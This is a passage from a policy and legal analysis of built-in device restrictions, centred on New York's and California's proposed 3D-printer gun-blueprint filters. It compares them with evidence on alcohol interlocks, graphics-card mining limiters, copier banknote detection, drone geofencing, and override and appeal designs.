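New York allows 90 days to set up a working group of experts, which has a year from its first meeting to recommend minimum standards. The state then has nine months to write rules, and the sales ban begins a year after that, so the whole process could take three years. If the group finds that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to write any rules until the group finds otherwise.

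California relies on ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards. From July 2027 at the latest, the state's Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If a published standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has 24 months to issue its own requirements. The sales ban starts one year later. If ASTM has not published a blocking standard by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking, and the ban may never start.

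These conditions protect lawful users less than they seem to, because neither law sets a maximum rate of false blocks or defines feasibility in terms of one. Regulators might call a filter feasible because it is easy to install and good at finding gun parts, even if it also stops thousands of harmless jobs. Both states will set minimum performance standards later, which could include a limit on mistakes.

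### The case for the filter and the objections

People who make guns at home can avoid the background checks and serial numbers that come with buying from a licensed dealer, and police find these "ghost guns" hard to trace. A committee analysis for the California Legislature argues that although printing a gun without a licence is already illegal, there are "no true barriers" to doing it. A filter would act before the gun is made.

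US police forces sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to Lieb (2026), in *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns*. The government report behind these figures didn't include the number that were 3D-printed. The figures therefore show that homemade guns are a growing problem, but not how much of that problem a printer filter could address.

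*Leading the Way* (2026), by the gun-control campaign group Everytown, gives more direct evidence. Police in San Jose found 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns and two printers in an 18-year-old's bedroom. Investigators in Modesto recovered 105 machine-gun conversion devices and a printed ghost gun. Cases like these suggest that one person with a printer can supply many others, so stopping a single user could prevent more than one crime.

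Opponents mostly argue that a filter would burden the wrong people. Rory Mir of EFF told Lieb that harmless pipes might look like gun parts, and an S-shaped wall hanger like an auto sear, a small part that makes a semi-automatic weapon fire continuously. Mir and Nathan Sheard call print blocking "simply unfeasible" in EFF's *Stop New York's Attack on 3D Printing* (2026) and warn of harm to free expression, competition and privacy.

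Adafruit, which makes open-source hardware, argues that the New York proposal and a similar one in Washington State could damage education and innovation while doing little to stop criminals, according to 3D Printing Industry. The Association of 3D Printing, a trade group, supports both states' legislation, but its executive chairman, Bill Decker, told Lieb that "it's not going to work" and called it mainly a political statement.

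Gun-rights groups object to the aim as well as the method. NRA-ILA's *California* (2026), from the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, describes AB 2047 as turning every 3D printer into a device under government oversight. NRA-ILA's executive director told Lieb that such laws restrict only responsible people, who already follow the law.

Both sides would have a better argument if they had measured error rates. A manager at Physna, a company that sells shape-matching software, told Lieb that geometric search is "mature" and ready for this use, but gave no accuracy figure. Mir's pipe and wall hanger are plausible examples, but they don't show how often a filter would make such mistakes.

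### How a detector decides

A designer usually draws an object in design software, which converts it into a mesh of small triangles that describes its surface. Another program turns the mesh into movements for the printer. *SAMS* (2026), a research paper on finding faults in such mesh files, explains that blueprint detection would need to verify that a model does not match a known threat.

A detector that looked only for exact copies of known gun files would hardly ever block anything else, but anyone could defeat it by moving a few points in the mesh. The system that Lieb describes would therefore reject designs that are similar to gun parts in a library. Somebody has to choose how similar a design must be before it is rejected, and a stricter setting catches more altered gun parts but also blocks more lawful objects, such as pipes.

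### The arithmetic of rare crimes

The effect of that choice depends heavily on how rare gun parts are. Nobody has good figures for this, so the following numbers are assumptions to illustrate the calculation.

Suppose people send 1,000,000 jobs to their 3D printers, and 20 of the jobs are gun parts. A detector that catches 95% of gun parts and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would block 19 gun parts and about 10,000 other jobs. Only about one in 527 blocked jobs would be a gun part.

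If the detector instead flags 0.01% of lawful jobs, it still stops 19 gun parts, but it blocks only about 100 lawful jobs.

| Share of lawful jobs wrongly flagged (assumed) | Gun parts stopped | Lawful jobs stopped | Lawful jobs stopped per gun part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | about 10,000 | about 526 |
| 0.1% | 19 | about 1,000 | about 53 |
| 0.01% | 19 | about 100 | about 5 |

Cutting the error rate on lawful jobs from 1% to 0.01% would let through about 9,900 more of them, whereas raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would stop only one more gun part. A vendor's claim that a detector is "99% accurate" is of little use unless the vendor states the two rates separately. On these numbers, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.998% accurate, because it would be right about every lawful job.

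The number of gun parts affects how much the public benefits from a filter. If 200 of the million jobs were gun parts, the detector with a 1% error rate would stop 190 of them and still block about 10,000 lawful jobs. The public benefit would be ten times as large, with the same harm to lawful users. Supporters of a filter should therefore try to estimate how often people print gun parts, as well as how many guns police recover.

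The count also has to include the cost of each false block. Suppose a false block wastes $20 of someone's time and materials. At an error rate of 1%, users would lose about $200,000, or roughly $10,500 for each gun part stopped. At 0.01%, they would lose about $105 per part. Either price might be worth paying to prevent a shooting, but stopping a print job doesn't always prevent someone from making a gun, because some people will use another printer or make the part another way.

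A total like this also doesn't show who is affected. A detector that always applies the same rule to the same file doesn't spread its mistakes randomly. If it rejects the file for a plumber's fitting once, it will reject that file every time, and it may well reject the next five versions. Suppose the 10,000 false blocks fall on 500 people. Each loses 20 jobs, and some may lose a whole line of work, while most owners never notice the filter. On Thomson's view of shared burdens, those 500 people have a claim to help even if the total harm is acceptable.

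Regulators could measure a detector's error rate before the ban starts by testing it on lawful files that people really print. To be 95% confident that it wrongly flags fewer than 0.01% of such files, they would have to test about 30,000 of them, chosen at random, without a single false flag. They should also test pipes, brackets, hooks, toy guns and machine parts separately. A random sample might consist mostly of figurines and phone stands, so a low average could hide a very high error rate for people whose work most resembles gun-making.

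### Mistakes by design and mistakes of measurement

Rich identifies two sources of overblocking, and better engineering can reduce only one of them.

Some false blocks come from the design of the restriction. A device can't measure intent, so when a crime depends on it, a restriction has to block some lawful conduct, miss some crimes, or both. New York defines a conversion part partly by what its maker designed and intended it to do, but a 3D printer can check only the part's shape.

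A filter can also block people who have legal permission to print a gun. In California it is illegal to print a gun without a licence, so a licensed manufacturer may be allowed to print one. But the final act exempts only prop makers' printers. Unless the Department of Justice adds an exception, the filter will stop the licensed manufacturer even if it identifies the part correctly. New York exempts some licensed gunsmiths but not prop makers. California's exception for prop makers is itself narrow. It requires that the printer be used exclusively for props, so it doesn't cover a film studio that also uses its printer to make camera brackets.

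Other false blocks come from measurement error. Rich divides these errors into mistakes within the device's expected margin and malfunctions. The planned alcohol sensor for cars, for example, should be precise to 0.0003 grams per decilitre. With a legal limit of 0.08, its designers could set it to stop drivers at 0.0797. It would then stop everyone over the limit except when it malfunctioned, but would also stop a few people just under it.

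Rich recommends a setting of this kind. Alcohol makes driving more dangerous even below the legal limit, so the lawful drivers the sensor stops are the ones most likely to hurt somebody. Criminal law traditionally follows the opposite principle, that it is better to free ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person. Rich thinks the difference is reasonable because a block does much less damage than a criminal conviction.

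The argument doesn't transfer well to printers. A driver just below the limit is slightly dangerous, but someone who prints a pipe that looks slightly like a gun barrel is no more dangerous than someone who prints a vase. An object's resemblance to a gun part is little evidence of the risk from the person printing it. A regulator who sets a printer filter to err on the side of blocking therefore needs a different justification, such as how much harm one missed part could cause.

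Another choice is whether a broken device should block everything or nothing. Rich is most concerned about sober drivers who can't get to work or to a doctor because a sensor has failed. Both printer laws appear to choose blocking, because they let the printer start only after the algorithm has cleared the file. If the checking software crashed or couldn't read an unusual file, a compliant printer would have to refuse the job. An accuracy test would miss these failures unless it also counted the jobs that the detector failed to evaluate.

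Rich also asks what kind of lawful conduct a restriction stops. A block on making an illegal drug might also stop people from making similar toxic chemicals that have no legitimate use, which would matter little. Wrongly blocking a part for a hospital device would matter much more, even if it happened less often. When the blocked conduct is constitutionally protected, the number of mistakes may not be the deciding issue.

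### When a false block stops speech

US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, government measures that stop people from expressing something instead of punishing them afterwards. In *Lovell v. City of Griffin* (1938), the Supreme Court struck down a city's rule requiring official permission to distribute literature. Permission systems are dangerous because an official can silence a lawful speaker before any court has considered the case, and the public may never learn what the speaker wanted to say.

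Rich argues that restrictions built into a device are "true prior restraints" when they block protected expression. Courts normally tolerate a law that covers a little too much speech, because they can correct its mistakes case by case when the state prosecutes someone. A built-in restriction stops the speech beforehand, so there is no prosecution in which a court could correct the mistake.

A Pennsylvania law required internet providers to block sites that contained child sexual abuse images, but the providers' methods also blocked unrelated sites at the same internet addresses. In 2004 a federal court found that providers had blocked more than a million innocent sites in trying to block about 400 illegal ones. It held that the law violated the First Amendment, although nobody has a right to distribute the images.

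For printers, the argument covers only some false blocks. A pipe fitting expresses nothing, and a state can reply that its law regulates the making of objects, whatever ideas their makers hold. That reply is strong for a working gun part, which can fire a bullet even if an artist has mounted it in a sculpture. It is much weaker for a solid plastic replica that an artist wants to use in a work about gun violence. The replica cannot fire, and the printer would block it because it looks like a gun part, which is why the artist wants it.

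Design files raise a harder question because they can communicate information as well as direct a machine. Farrar, in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, notes that New York has also made it a felony to distribute gun-printing code without the required licences. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule on kits for making guns at home, but Farrar points out that it did not consider whether code is more like protected speech or a gun component. EFF fears that journalists and researchers who share files could be prosecuted, though that danger comes from the criminal law on files and would exist even if no printer had a filter.

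Gun owners may have a constitutional claim too, since the Second Amendment protects the right to keep and bear arms. Courts have not settled whether it also protects making a gun at home. If they decided it does, a filter that stopped every homemade gun would block protected conduct by design.

Even if a filter restrains speech, a quick appeal could help the state defend it. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that the censor must prove a film is unprotected, that any restraint before a court rules must be brief, and that the court must rule promptly. A printer that rejects a sculpture and offers no appeal would meet none of these conditions.

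### Notice and appeal for people wrongly blocked

The plumber can't rely on free speech but may be entitled to due process. The US Constitution forbids states from taking away someone's liberty or property without fair procedures, which usually means telling them about the decision and giving them a chance to contest it.

Courts decide how much procedure is necessary using the factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which a man complained that the government had ended his disability benefits without a prior hearing. They consider how important the private interest is, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much it would help to add safeguards. They weigh these against the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. The Supreme Court ruled against the man, who could respond in writing before the decision and get a full hearing later.

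A printer owner would first have to show that the state had taken something away. This is easier to show if a mandatory update added the filter than if the printer came with it. Legislators can provide an appeal in either case, and the plumber needs one just as much whether or not a court would order it.

If the claim gets that far, the error rate matters again. With the assumed numbers, more than 99% of blocks would be mistakes at an error rate of 1%, and about 84% would still be mistakes at 0.01%. A person looking at the file could probably correct many of these, since a plumber can explain what a fitting is for. If each review took five minutes, checking every blocked job would take about 835 hours at the higher error rate and about 10 hours at the lower one. A more accurate detector would therefore reduce both the need for appeals and the time spent reviewing them.

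The Supreme Court has allowed states to suspend driving licences before a hearing, partly because the suspension was short and the danger serious. Rich concludes that the Constitution would not require a state to hold a hearing before the alcohol sensor stopped a car, since requiring one would make the sensor useless. But a wrongly blocked driver might be entitled to a hearing afterwards and to some remedy, so the device should record how it reached its decision.

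A prompt review would help printer owners more than drivers, because a reviewer can still release a blocked design file the next day, while a sober driver who misses a medical appointment can't get it back. Without review, printer owners would also suffer more lasting harm than drivers. A faulty sensor blocks a driver only until someone repairs it, but a filter that wrongly blocks a file will keep blocking it until someone corrects the filter.

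Neither state's printer law gives users an appeal. New York allows private lawsuits by people harmed by a violation of its sales rules, but a false block by a printer that complies with those rules is not a violation. Regulators could still fill this gap when they write the standards. A workable procedure would include the following:

- The printer tells the user that the gun filter stopped the job, so that the user doesn't mistake the block for a fault, and explains how to appeal.
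- It keeps a record of the file's identity, the version of the detector and the reason for the block.
- A person who doesn't work for the company that made the detector reviews the file by a fixed deadline, with a faster route for urgent work such as medical parts.
- If the reviewer can't show that the design is illegal, the printer releases it.
- The user can take a refusal to court without first having to print the part illegally.

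A full explanation could conflict with security. If the notice named the gun part that the file resembled and the features that matched, a criminal could alter the design until it passed. New York also restricts access to its library, so an ordinary user could not examine the evidence. An independent reviewer with access to both the file and the library could resolve much of this conflict, although the user would have to show a stranger the design.

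A successful appeal should apply to everyone whose printer blocks the same design. Thousands of people may download the same bracket or pipe fitting, and each would otherwise have to appeal separately. If the reviewer clears a design, the detector's maker should add it to a list of permitted files on every printer that uses the detector.

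## Whether the restriction works better than milder measures

Even if a printer filter never blocked a harmless part such as a plumber's fitting, it would be hard to justify if it did not reduce shootings, or if ordinary policing would reduce them just as much. Both points are part of the proportionality test. The best evidence comes from cars, because researchers have spent decades comparing drivers with and without a built-in restriction. There is much less evidence on graphics cards, copiers and drones.

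### Interlocks for convicted drivers

US states usually set alcohol interlocks to block drivers at 0.02 to 0.04 grams per decilitre, below the legal limit of 0.08 in most states (Teoh, Fell and colleagues, 2021, *State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes*).

A trial in Maryland randomly assigned repeat offenders either to an interlock for a year or to a control group. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Alcohol Ignition Interlocks* reports that 17 of 698 drivers in the interlock group reoffended (2.4%), compared with 46 of 689 in the control group (6.7%), a 64% lower rate. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the difference arose because the interlock group had more careful drivers.

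Other studies found effects of about the same size. The CDC's *Ignition Interlocks Reduce Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2011) cites a review of 15 studies, in which the re-arrest rate for drivers with interlocks was a median of 67% lower than for drivers whose licences were suspended. All these figures count only offenders the police caught.

Researchers disagree about what happens after the interlock is removed. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) found that re-arrests returned to the level of the comparison groups. In the Maryland trial, the benefit also disappeared in the following year. But Blueprints' *Maryland Ignition Interlock License Restriction* describes a second Maryland study, in which drivers kept the interlock for two years. Their risk of an alcohol offence was 36% lower during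 that time and 32% lower in the two years afterwards.

The most favourable results come from *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Alcohol Ignition Interlock Program*, Blom's study of a Dutch programme that ran from 2011 to 2016. Participants had an interlock for at least two years, along with feedback on their breath tests and some education. During the interlock period, offenders who had instead chosen a five-year licence suspension reoffended about ten times as often. In the longer term, participants reoffended less than half as often as comparable offenders who had received only criminal penalties. This lasting effect may come more from the feedback and education than from the device, but the study can't separate them. Participants who had first been in trouble with the law before age 16 showed no significant benefit.

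The Dutch government ended the programme in 2016, before anyone had properly evaluated it, because of legal concerns about proportionality and about punishing people twice for one offence. Even an effective restriction can therefore fail the other parts of the test.

For a convicted driver, the interlock is in one sense the milder measure, since the usual alternative is a driving ban. It also seems to work better than a ban, because many banned drivers carry on driving. That may explain why fewer than 10% of eligible offenders generally entered interlock programmes, as Elder and colleagues report. In one study, though, about two-thirds accepted an interlock when the alternative was electronically monitored house arrest.

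Offenders can also say they have no car and then drive somebody else's, but Elder and colleagues cite evidence that access to another car did not greatly reduce the device's effect.

### What interlock laws did to deaths

A device may do little for public safety if few people have it, even if it works for those who do. Teoh and colleagues therefore counted all drivers over the legal limit in fatal crashes for each quarter from 2001 to 2019, in every state except California, and compared states and periods with different laws. To allow for changes in traffic and car safety, they adjusted for the number of drivers in fatal crashes that involved no impaired driver.

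| Who must have an interlock | Impaired drivers in fatal crashes, compared with no such law |
|---|---|
| Repeat offenders | 9% fewer |
| Repeat offenders and those far over the limit | 20% fewer |
| All convicted drunk drivers | 26% fewer |

The last figure, 26%, is larger than interlocks alone can easily explain. Elder and colleagues put the share of fatally injured drinking drivers with an earlier drink-driving offence at 35% to 40%. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* estimates that about 20% of offenders had an interlock in 2013. If interlocks cut drunk driving by 64% among drivers who have them, their direct effect would be a fall of roughly 5%. A 26% fall would require nearly everyone with an earlier offence to have one, however long ago the offence was.

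Teoh and colleagues suggest that the laws also deter people who have never been convicted, because they don't want the expense and trouble of an interlock. If so, much of the benefit comes from the threat of the restriction, which is an ordinary form of deterrence. Alternatively, states with strict interlock laws may have differed in ways the study could not measure, such as how actively their police enforced drink-driving law.

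Counts of blocked attempts are weaker evidence than either kind of study. According to eDriving, the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving says that interlocks stopped drivers with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 or higher from starting a car more than 336,000 times in 2025. Some of those drivers will have tried several times, taken another car, or waited until they could pass.

### An alcohol sensor in every new car

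In 2021 Congress ordered a much broader measure. It told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, to require all new passenger cars to have technology that detects whether a driver is impaired, without the driver having to do anything, and prevents or limits driving if so.

NHTSA missed the November 2024 deadline for the rule. In its February 2026 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, the agency says it knows of no commercially available product that detects alcohol both accurately and passively, and it gives no date for a rule. In January 2026, the House rejected an attempt to block the mandate's funding, according to The Dallas Express. CBT News reports that a bill to repeal the mandate remained in committee.

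Supporters of requiring alcohol interlocks for all drivers argue that installing them only after a conviction is too late to prevent most drink-driving deaths. Elder and colleagues estimate that at least 60% of the drinking drivers who die in crashes have no earlier offence. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08% or higher.

NHTSA's main concern is accuracy. Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year, and the agency warns that even 99.9% accuracy could mean "millions to tens of millions" of errors. That range looks low, because an error on one trip in 1,000 would mean about 227 million errors a year. NHTSA may be assuming that mistakes would occur mostly among drivers near the limit.

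Even 227 million false blocks might be worth accepting. If the sensor prevented all 12,429 deaths, there would be about 18,000 false blocks for each life saved. NHTSA values preventing a death at about $14.1 million, so the sensor would break even if the average false block cost a sober driver less than about $770. A real sensor would miss some drunk drivers, which lowers the break-even figure. Waiting two minutes for a second reading costs a driver far less than $770, but being stranded overnight in winter could cost far more. The accuracy a regulator should require therefore depends heavily on whether a wrongly blocked driver can quickly get going again.

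Either of two milder measures would encourage manufacturers to improve the sensors before any law relied on them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety plans to make features that address risky behaviour, such as impaired driving, part of the criteria for its top safety award by 2030, and NHTSA is considering telling buyers which cars have the technology. However, heavy drinkers are probably the least likely to choose such a car.

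### The graphics card limiter

Cryptocurrency miners could earn money by defeating the limiter on Nvidia's graphics cards. They were buying cards that Nvidia had designed for gamers. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and halve the mining speed, and that the company would sell separate processors to professional miners.

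The GeForce RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021 with a limit on cryptocurrency mining. By 16 March, Nvidia itself had released a driver without the limit (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). Nvidia extended the limit to more cards that May, and programmers then found ways to recover up to 70% of their mining performance. On 7 May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced software that removed the limit completely (The Block, 2022, *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*). Tom's Hardware tested the software and confirmed that it worked, although not yet on two newer models (*Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*).

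Therefore, nobody defeated the limiter completely on most cards until a little over 14 months after the first sale, but miners had recovered part of the lost speed well before then. Even a weakened limit might have been enough, since Nvidia needed to discourage miners only during a shortage. By the time NiceHash succeeded, card prices were falling and some cards were selling at or below their list price. Digital Trends' *Nvidia just changed its mind on a controversial cryptomining feature* later reported that Nvidia seemed to have dropped the limiter.

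None of this shows that the limiter helped gamers get more cards. Prices could have fallen because mining had become less profitable, and there was no similar market without a limiter for comparison. The limiter's history is also discouraging for a government that wants a permanent block. Once one company found a way around the limiter, every miner with an affected card could use the same method and had a financial reason to do so.

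### Banknotes and copiers

Banknote detection has probably reached more people than any of the other restrictions, but its effect is the hardest to measure. The Bank for International Settlements announced that the system was ready in *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004). In the United States, the share of detected counterfeits made digitally rose from under 1% in 1995 to 54% in 2005, according to the National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006).

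Those figures don't show that the system failed. Cheap scanners and colour printers spread during the same decade, and older machines without the detector remained in use. The share could also have risen because other kinds of counterfeiting declined. Investigators would need to compare the number of forgeries from machines with and without the detector.

A better reason to expect some benefit is that a scanner that blocks copying of banknotes may well deter the type of counterfeiter the National Academies call the "opportunist". These are typically young adults, with a median age of perhaps 18, who use ordinary equipment and make only a few notes at a time.

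Central banks can also take the milder step of making notes harder to copy, with raised printing and colour-changing ink, which doesn't restrict anyone's computer. These features help only if shopkeepers check for them, so the detector still has a use, but they leave less harm for it to prevent.

### Drones that warn instead of stopping

For about a decade, the Chinese manufacturer DJI blocked its drones from flying near places such as major airports unless the pilot obtained an unlock. In January 2025, it replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss. DJI argued that pilots should be responsible for their flights and regulators for enforcing the rules. It also pointed out that US rules now require most drones to broadcast their identity and location, which makes offenders easier to find.

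DJI said that a similar change in Europe the year before had produced no evidence of greater risk. Brendan Schulman, its former head of policy, disagreed with the decision and said there was substantial evidence that the blocks had made aviation safer. Neither statement settles the matter, because a manufacturer that no longer wants to run a system has an interest in finding it unnecessary, and a safety benefit from the early years might have shrunk as pilots learned the rules.

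Four days before DJI announced that it would remove its blocks on flights in forbidden airspace, a drone hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles and put it out of service. The drone's pilot later pleaded guilty to a federal offence. The blocks were still in use at the time, so their removal can't have caused the collision. A useful study would count drones in forbidden airspace before and after the change, adjust for the number of flights, and compare the result with results from countries that kept the blocks.

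### Where blocked offenders go

A restriction can work perfectly on one device and still prevent no harm if offenders move to another device, place or crime. Criminologists call this displacement. In *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?*, Clarke (2012) describes a natural experiment with steering locks. When England required them only on new cars, thieves turned to older ones. Germany required them on all cars, and car theft fell immediately and stayed down.

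Exempting old devices from the restriction protects people who already own them, but it also leaves offenders with a supply of unrestricted devices. That supply shrinks as old devices wear out, which takes much longer for a metalworking mill than for a phone.

Displacement is rarely complete, though. Germany began to penalise motorcyclists without helmets in 1980, so anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse, without a helmet, became conspicuous. Motorcycle thefts fell from 153,153 that year to 54,208 in 1986. Car thefts rose by about 6,000 over the same period, which would account for only about 6% of the fall even if every extra theft was displaced. Bicycle thefts rose at first but ended below their starting level.

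Clarke also cites a review of 102 evaluations of measures that reduce opportunities for crime. The review found no displacement in 68 of them, and where displacement occurred, it never cancelled the whole benefit. In 39 studies, crime also fell outside the area or targets the measure covered.

These results deserve some caution, partly because Clarke helped found this approach to crime prevention and spent decades defending it. Researchers also look for displacement in nearby streets or similar crimes, so they could miss an offender who moves further away. Most of the measures concerned physical places and goods, whereas an offender can download replacement software in minutes.

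### Honest users and determined offenders

Critics of built-in restrictions often say that they restrict honest people while determined offenders get around them. Nvidia's limiter is a good example. It halved the mining speed of gaming cards for owners who lawfully mined overnight to earn a little money, while people who mined for a living had a strong incentive to look for a way around it.

Defenders reply that most offenders aren't determined. Many crimes happen because somebody notices an easy chance, and a little extra effort puts them off. The German motorcycle thefts fit this account well. There is evidence that obstacles can stop even acts with much stronger motives. After Britain removed carbon monoxide from household gas to save money, suicides in England and Wales fell by about 35% between 1963 and 1975, and few people switched to other methods.

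Requiring extra effort can stop professionals too. Criminals who copied the identities of mobile phones to make free calls cost the US industry as much as $800 million in 1996. Phone companies changed their systems and eliminated the problem, and Clarke reports no shift to the next most common kind of phone fraud. The companies controlled the networks that every cloned phone had to use, whereas Nvidia was trying to control cards that miners already owned.

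Both sides can therefore be right about different crimes. An assessor can decide between them by finding out the following:

- *How much of the harm do casual offenders cause?* The number of offenders can mislead. If 90 of every 100 people who print a gun part do so casually but the other ten supply most of the guns used in crimes, a filter that stops only the 90 will do little.
- *Does one person's success help everyone else?* It does if that person can publish the method, as with copy protection.
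- *How good is the next best way to commit the offence?* A thief without a motorcycle may have to walk home. A forger whose scanner refuses may have an older one in the cupboard.
- *Did total harm fall?* The answer needs a comparison with similar people or places that did not get the restriction.

Where determined offenders cause most of the harm and can share their methods, the critics are probably right, and the restriction will do lawful users more harm than it prevents. It may still be worth having if even a delay is useful, as it was during the graphics card shortage.

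### The ladder of measures

A government can choose among more and less intrusive measures to prevent a harm. The mildness part of the proportionality test is easier to apply if these measures are ranked from least to most intrusive, and measures against speeding provide an example at every level.

| Measure | Example for speeding | What it costs people who would have obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment after the act | A fine after a camera records the car | Very little |
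| Warning | A sound when the car exceeds the limit | Distraction, especially if the car has misread the sign |
| Logging | A record of speeds that a court or an insurer can read | Privacy |
| Block with an override | A car that slows down unless the driver presses harder on the pedal | A moment's effort |
| Block only for people found to have offended | A limiter that a court orders for a convicted speeder | Nothing, unless they share the offender's car |
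| Block for everyone | A limiter that no driver can override | The ability to speed in an emergency or when the limiter is wrong |

The order is only a rough guide. A log of every journey by every driver may be more intrusive overall than a block on a few hundred convicted people. An assessor should compare measures by how much each person loses and how many people are affected.

The European Union chose an intermediate measure against speeding. Since July 2024, all new cars sold there have had to include intelligent speed assistance, which uses cameras, maps or both to determine the local limit. Manufacturers can have the car warn the driver by sound or vibration, push back against the accelerator, or gently reduce power. The driver can always override the system with the accelerator or switch it off for the journey, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

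Such an easy override weakens the system's effect. In a British trial of a similar system, Lai and Carsten (2012) found that it reduced speeding, but that drivers tended to override it on the roads where it was perhaps most needed. The result suggests that the system helps people who drift over the limit without noticing, but it is much weaker evidence that the system restrains people who speed on purpose.

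Some US states have gone further, but only for dangerous speeders. Under a Virginia law in force since July 2026, courts can put some of them, including people caught driving at over 100 miles an hour, on a programme that fits their cars with a speed limiter. Washington State has passed a similar law that starts in 2029 and will let drivers exceed the limit three times a month. These laws are too new to have shown results. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required only a speeding warning in every new car, so a milder measure for everyone can be harder to pass than a stricter one for offenders.

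### Targeted and blanket restrictions

A targeted restriction has the advantages that the person has already had a hearing and that the burden falls where the risk is highest. Elder and colleagues report that convicted drunk drivers are 4.1 times as likely as the average licensed driver to be in a fatal crash while intoxicated. But the restriction can prevent a first offence only by deterrence.

A blanket restriction makes most sense when nobody can identify the offenders in advance and the burden on everyone else is tiny. In 1982 somebody put cyanide in bottles of the painkiller Tylenol in American shops, and seven people died. Police never found the killer. Freilich and Newman (2015), in *Transforming Piecemeal Social Engineering into "Grand" Crime Prevention Policy*, point out that shops could have responded locally by installing cameras or moving the bottles behind the counter. Instead,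 the manufacturer introduced packaging that shows whether it has been opened, and most makers of similar products followed. Breaking the seal takes customers a few seconds and doesn't prevent any lawful use.

The Tylenol case also shows that the best place to intervene may be far from the crime. This can be a reason to regulate someone other than the device's owner. Before restricting every printer, for instance, a legislature might ask whether controlling sales of ammunition, or of gun parts that are hard to print, would prevent as many shootings.

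### Kinds of override

Whether a block is mild or severe depends a great deal on the way past it, and designers have several choices.

A free override lets users bypass a restriction without giving a reason or leaving a record, much as a driver can override the speed limiter in a European car by pressing harder on the accelerator. This barely inconveniences honest users, but it prevents only careless misuse.

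A recorded override lets the user continue but makes them identifiable. DJI's earlier system, for example, let pilots in some areas unlock their own drones through a verified account. People with an honest reason can still act at once, and the record may deter someone planning a crime because it could identify them. However, recording overrides reduces users' privacy and doesn't deter anyone who uses a false identity.

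A rationed override, such as the three a month Washington allows, limits the damage from misuse without requiring anyone to judge each case. It suits emergencies that are rare for any one person, but a volunteer ambulance driver could use up a month's overrides in a week.

An override by approval makes the user apply first. DJI required this in its most sensitive areas, where pilots had to submit evidence of permission. This type of override is the hardest to abuse but the most damaging when time is short. DJI said its blocks had sometimes delayed emergency crews. Approval works better for users who can get it once in advance, such as a fire service or a licensed gunsmith.

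A designer can combine milder measures. For example, a car's alcohol sensor might let any driver take a second test immediately and use a recorded override once a year. A regulator should have evidence that people misuse the override often enough to defeat the sensor's purpose before leaving it out.

### When to move up a rung

A stricter measure should get credit only for the harm it prevents beyond what a milder one would prevent. Suppose a warning prevents 30 of every 100 accidents and a block prevents 40. The block's defenders have to show that preventing those 10 additional accidents justifies its extra burden.

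In Teoh and colleagues' figures, places that require interlocks only for repeat offenders have 91 impaired drivers in fatal crashes for every 100 in places with no interlock law. Where all offenders must have interlocks, the figure is 74, about 19% lower than 91. The added burden falls on first-time offenders, who must blow into a tube before each trip for a limited period after a court convicts them. If the association is causal, that burden is easy to justify. Requiring a sensor in every car would affect over 200 million licensed drivers, and would have to be justified by the deaths that still occur when all offenders must have interlocks.

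Moving up a rung is reasonable if all of these are true:

1. The milder measure has had a fair trial with proper enforcement, or there is specific evidence that it would fail. Continuing harm is not enough, since the stricter measure will not prevent all of it either.
2. The stricter measure would reach the people who cause the remaining harm, after allowing for displacement and evasion.
3. The additional harm it prevents is serious enough to justify the additional lawful uses it blocks, and the rights behind those uses are not so strong that no such gain could override them.
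4. No change to the override, or to the group of people it covers, would achieve nearly as much.
5. Somebody will measure the result, and the restriction will end or move down a rung if it fails.

The first condition has an exception when a single failure could kill thousands of people, because a government can't wait for milder measures to fail in practice. It has to rely instead on trials, near misses and evidence from similar dangers. This makes it more important to say openly how uncertain the evidence is, because almost any restriction looks justified if its supporters can assume a large enough disaster.

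Several signs suggest that a government has skipped a milder measure. The clearest is that the act isn't yet illegal, or that the police hardly enforce the law against it. US regulators required the seat-belt interlock before any state had made adults wear belts, and states later achieved high rates of belt use with ordinary fines. Another sign is that supporters compare their proposal only with doing nothing, or report how many attempts a device has blocked without estimating how many injuries or crimes it prevented. A proposal should also raise doubts if it covers everyone even though records already identify a small group who cause much of the harm, or if officials rejected an override without testing one.

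## Who controls the restriction and what it can see

An override protects users only for as long as the company that controls the software keeps it. DJI relaxed its flight limits by changing its software, and it could have tightened them in the same way. An assessor therefore needs to consider what a restriction does on the day of sale, who can change the rules afterwards, and what the device records about its users.

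### Power that nobody has used

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that such power can be objectionable even if its holder behaves well. In *Republicanism* (1997), he describes domination as being subject to someone who can interfere in your choices as they please. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but could do so at any time, so the slave has reason to keep the master happy. Pettit concludes that the slave is unfree even though nobody is interfering.

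Someone can also interfere with you without dominating you. Suppose you want to drink less, so you give a friend the key to your drinks cupboard and ask them to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If you demand the key one evening and the friend refuses, they interfere with your choice but don't dominate you, because you set the terms and can end the arrangement.

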